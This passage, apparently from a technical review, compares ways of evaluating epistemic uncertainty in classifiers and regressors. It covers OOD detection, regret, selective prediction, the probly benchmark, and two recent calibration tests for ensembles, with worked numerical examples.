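Selective prediction agreed with the regret task much more closely, with a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H. It needs only one label per image, so it could be a practical substitute for measured regret when regret makes up most of the error, as it did on CIFAR-10H, where it accounted for 69% of the expected log loss. When noise makes up most of the error, the two tasks can rank images differently. Suppose people split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on one image, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.5. The model's expected log loss is 0.69, but its regret is 0. On a second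 image, everyone says "cat" and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, so its expected log loss and regret are both 0.60. Selective prediction would reject the first image before the second, and the regret task would do the opposite.

The comparison is limited because the researchers measured regret only on ordinary test images. A method could order these images well and still be confident on distant inputs, or the reverse. Measuring regret on the OOD images would require correct answers, but a CIFAR-100 photograph belongs to none of the ten categories. Regression on simulated data, as in the pendulum tests, avoids this problem.

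### When distance does not imply uncertainty

The density-ratio argument implies that an unfamiliar input can have little regret. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, go further and argue that a correct Bayesian model can be confident about such inputs. Their example is a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. The data leave some doubt about where the boundary lies, but nearly every plausible boundary gives the same class to an input far to one side. The epistemic uncertainty for that input is therefore low, however far it is from the training data. They suggest that some failures on OOD benchmarks reflect this mismatch between unfamiliarity and epistemic uncertainty rather than a fault in the method.

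In a linear regression model, uncertainty about the slope widens the intervals farther from the training data. But the linear classifier's uncertainty stays low there, partly because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, as with the intensive-care records.

*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts whether an electronic component will fail at a given temperature. The training data run from 10 °C to 120 °C, and every component above 100 °C failed. A component at 500 °C is far out of distribution, but we know from background knowledge that it will almost certainly fail.

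They also discuss a dataset about which nobody has such knowledge. One class becomes steadily more common in one direction, and a new input lies far beyond the data in that direction. They consider maximal uncertainty wrong because the trend will probably continue, and minimal uncertainty wrong because it might not. An input equally far away at a right angle to the trend should usually get more uncertainty, but a measure based only on distance would give both inputs the same amount.

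Heiss and colleagues accept that in regression, epistemic uncertainty usually grows with distance from the training data. It need not grow when the inputs differ only in a feature that does not affect the outcome, as with the gap splits. A reliable physical law can also justify narrow error bars well outside the training range. An OOD test is therefore more defensible on regression data than on classification data, provided that the shift involves features that affect the outcome and takes the model beyond the range where it can safely extrapolate.

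Grünefeld and colleagues developed a method that estimates epistemic uncertainty from how strongly a prediction responds to small changes in the network's weights. They tested it by comparing its estimates with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small artificial problems, rather than by using OOD detection. In regression, the rank correlation was 0.99 on a linear problem and 0.81 on a nonlinear one, where a Laplace approximation reached 0.97. This comparison measures the intended quantity directly, but it is practical only for networks small enough for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

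### Reasons to keep the test

The main practical argument for the OOD test is still that it doesn't require any outcomes. Measuring regret at each input requires repeated outcomes, which for most regression datasets would mean running a new experiment.

It is also the right test when the aim is to flag strange inputs, such as readings from a faulty sensor, whether or not the model's predictions are still accurate. The density ratio is then the ideal score. But a detector that ignores the outcome may do this job better than predictive uncertainty, so this is a stronger argument for OOD detection as a task than for using predictive uncertainty to do it.

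Researchers who know these objections still use the test. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for uncertainty methods and a benchmark of them. Paplhám also co-wrote this paper, and the regret study used the library's implementations. The benchmark's three standard tasks are OOD detection, selective prediction and active learning. The paper notes that OOD detection most commonly serves as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty.

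The networks were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. The near-OOD images came from the SSB-hard and NINCO datasets. The far-OOD images came from iNaturalist, which contains images of plants and animals, and from a collection of textures. Each result is an average over three runs.

On the far-OOD images, several methods, including deep ensembles and CreRL, clearly outperformed a single ordinary network. CreRL predicts a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions. PostNet and an evidential network were among the worst. The single network was highly competitive on selective prediction, so the benefit of an ensemble might not be apparent from that task alone.

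The evidential network's poor result contrasts with its performance on CIFAR-10, where it ranked fifth of fourteen at near-OOD detection and first on regret under the log loss. The two studies used different datasets and network designs, so a method's rank on one OOD test may not hold on another.

Hofman and colleagues also used repeated labels to check whether a credal set contains the annotators' distribution, which is a form of coverage for epistemic uncertainty. They found that methods with higher coverage needed larger sets, the same trade-off as with ordinary intervals.

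### Calibration tests for epistemic uncertainty

Two recent proposals check epistemic uncertainty with only one label per input. Both are for classifiers.

*A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) evaluates ensembles and other sets of predictors. If such a set represents epistemic uncertainty correctly, some weighted average of its members' predictions should equal the true distribution at each input. That distribution is unknown, so the paper tests the weaker condition that some weighted average is calibrated. The weights can vary between inputs because different members may be better in different regions. The procedure learns the weights with a proper scoring rule, then applies a statistical test of calibration to the resulting predictions.

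The test requires labelled data from the distribution of interest, both to learn the weights and to check calibration. Failing is evidence that the set leaves out the truth, but passing is weaker evidence that the set contains it. Suppose half of all cases are positive, and the set's two members predict 0.2 and 0.8 for every input. Weighting them equally gives 0.5 everywhere, which is calibrated, so the set passes even though its predictions ignore the inputs. Like an OOD test, this test does not penalise a set for being too wide.

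In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes the expected epistemic calibration error for problems with two classes. It groups cases by the predictions of all the ensemble members, rather than by their average prediction as in ordinary calibration, so cases on which the members agree are separate from cases on which they disagree. In each group, the observed frequency of the positive class should match the average prediction.

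Hoarau proves that this is equivalent to a condition on the variance. Let r be the observed frequency in a group, and let the members' predictions have mean m and variance v. The average squared difference between r and a member's prediction is

(r − m)² + v

This equals v only if r = m. The calibration error is the average absolute difference between the two sides across all groups, weighted by group size.

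Suppose two members predict 0.6 and 0.8 for 100 cases, of which 90 are positive. The squared differences from 0.9 are 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.05. Subtracting the variance of the predictions, 0.01, gives an error of 0.04. If the members had predicted 0.5 and 0.9 instead, the average would be 0.08 and the variance 0.04, so the error would still be 0.04. The variance cancels, leaving (r − m)², the squared difference between the positive rate and the average prediction. When the groups are narrow, the measure can therefore detect a wrong average prediction where members disagree, but not whether their disagreement is too large or too small.

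The measure needs several predictors and enough test cases in every group. With ten predictors and five intervals for each one's prediction, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible groups. Clustering similar cases avoids most empty groups, and Hoarau found that a small number of groups can give satisfactory results.

One of Hoarau's artificial examples supports the objection about distance. A method that measured distance from the centre of each class gave high uncertainty in all four corners of the input space, but its predictions were not uniformly unreliable there. A deep ensemble's uncertainty matched its error more closely, although the two peaked in slightly different places.

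Hoarau compressed CIFAR-10 with an autoencoder and split it into ten two-class problems, on which DropConnect and Monte Carlo dropout did well. In the regret study, the same two methods ranked between tenth and twelfth of fourteen. The results do not contradict each other, because the experiments used different inputs and networks, but they show that direct measures of epistemic uncertainty can rate the same method as differently as OOD detection and regret do.
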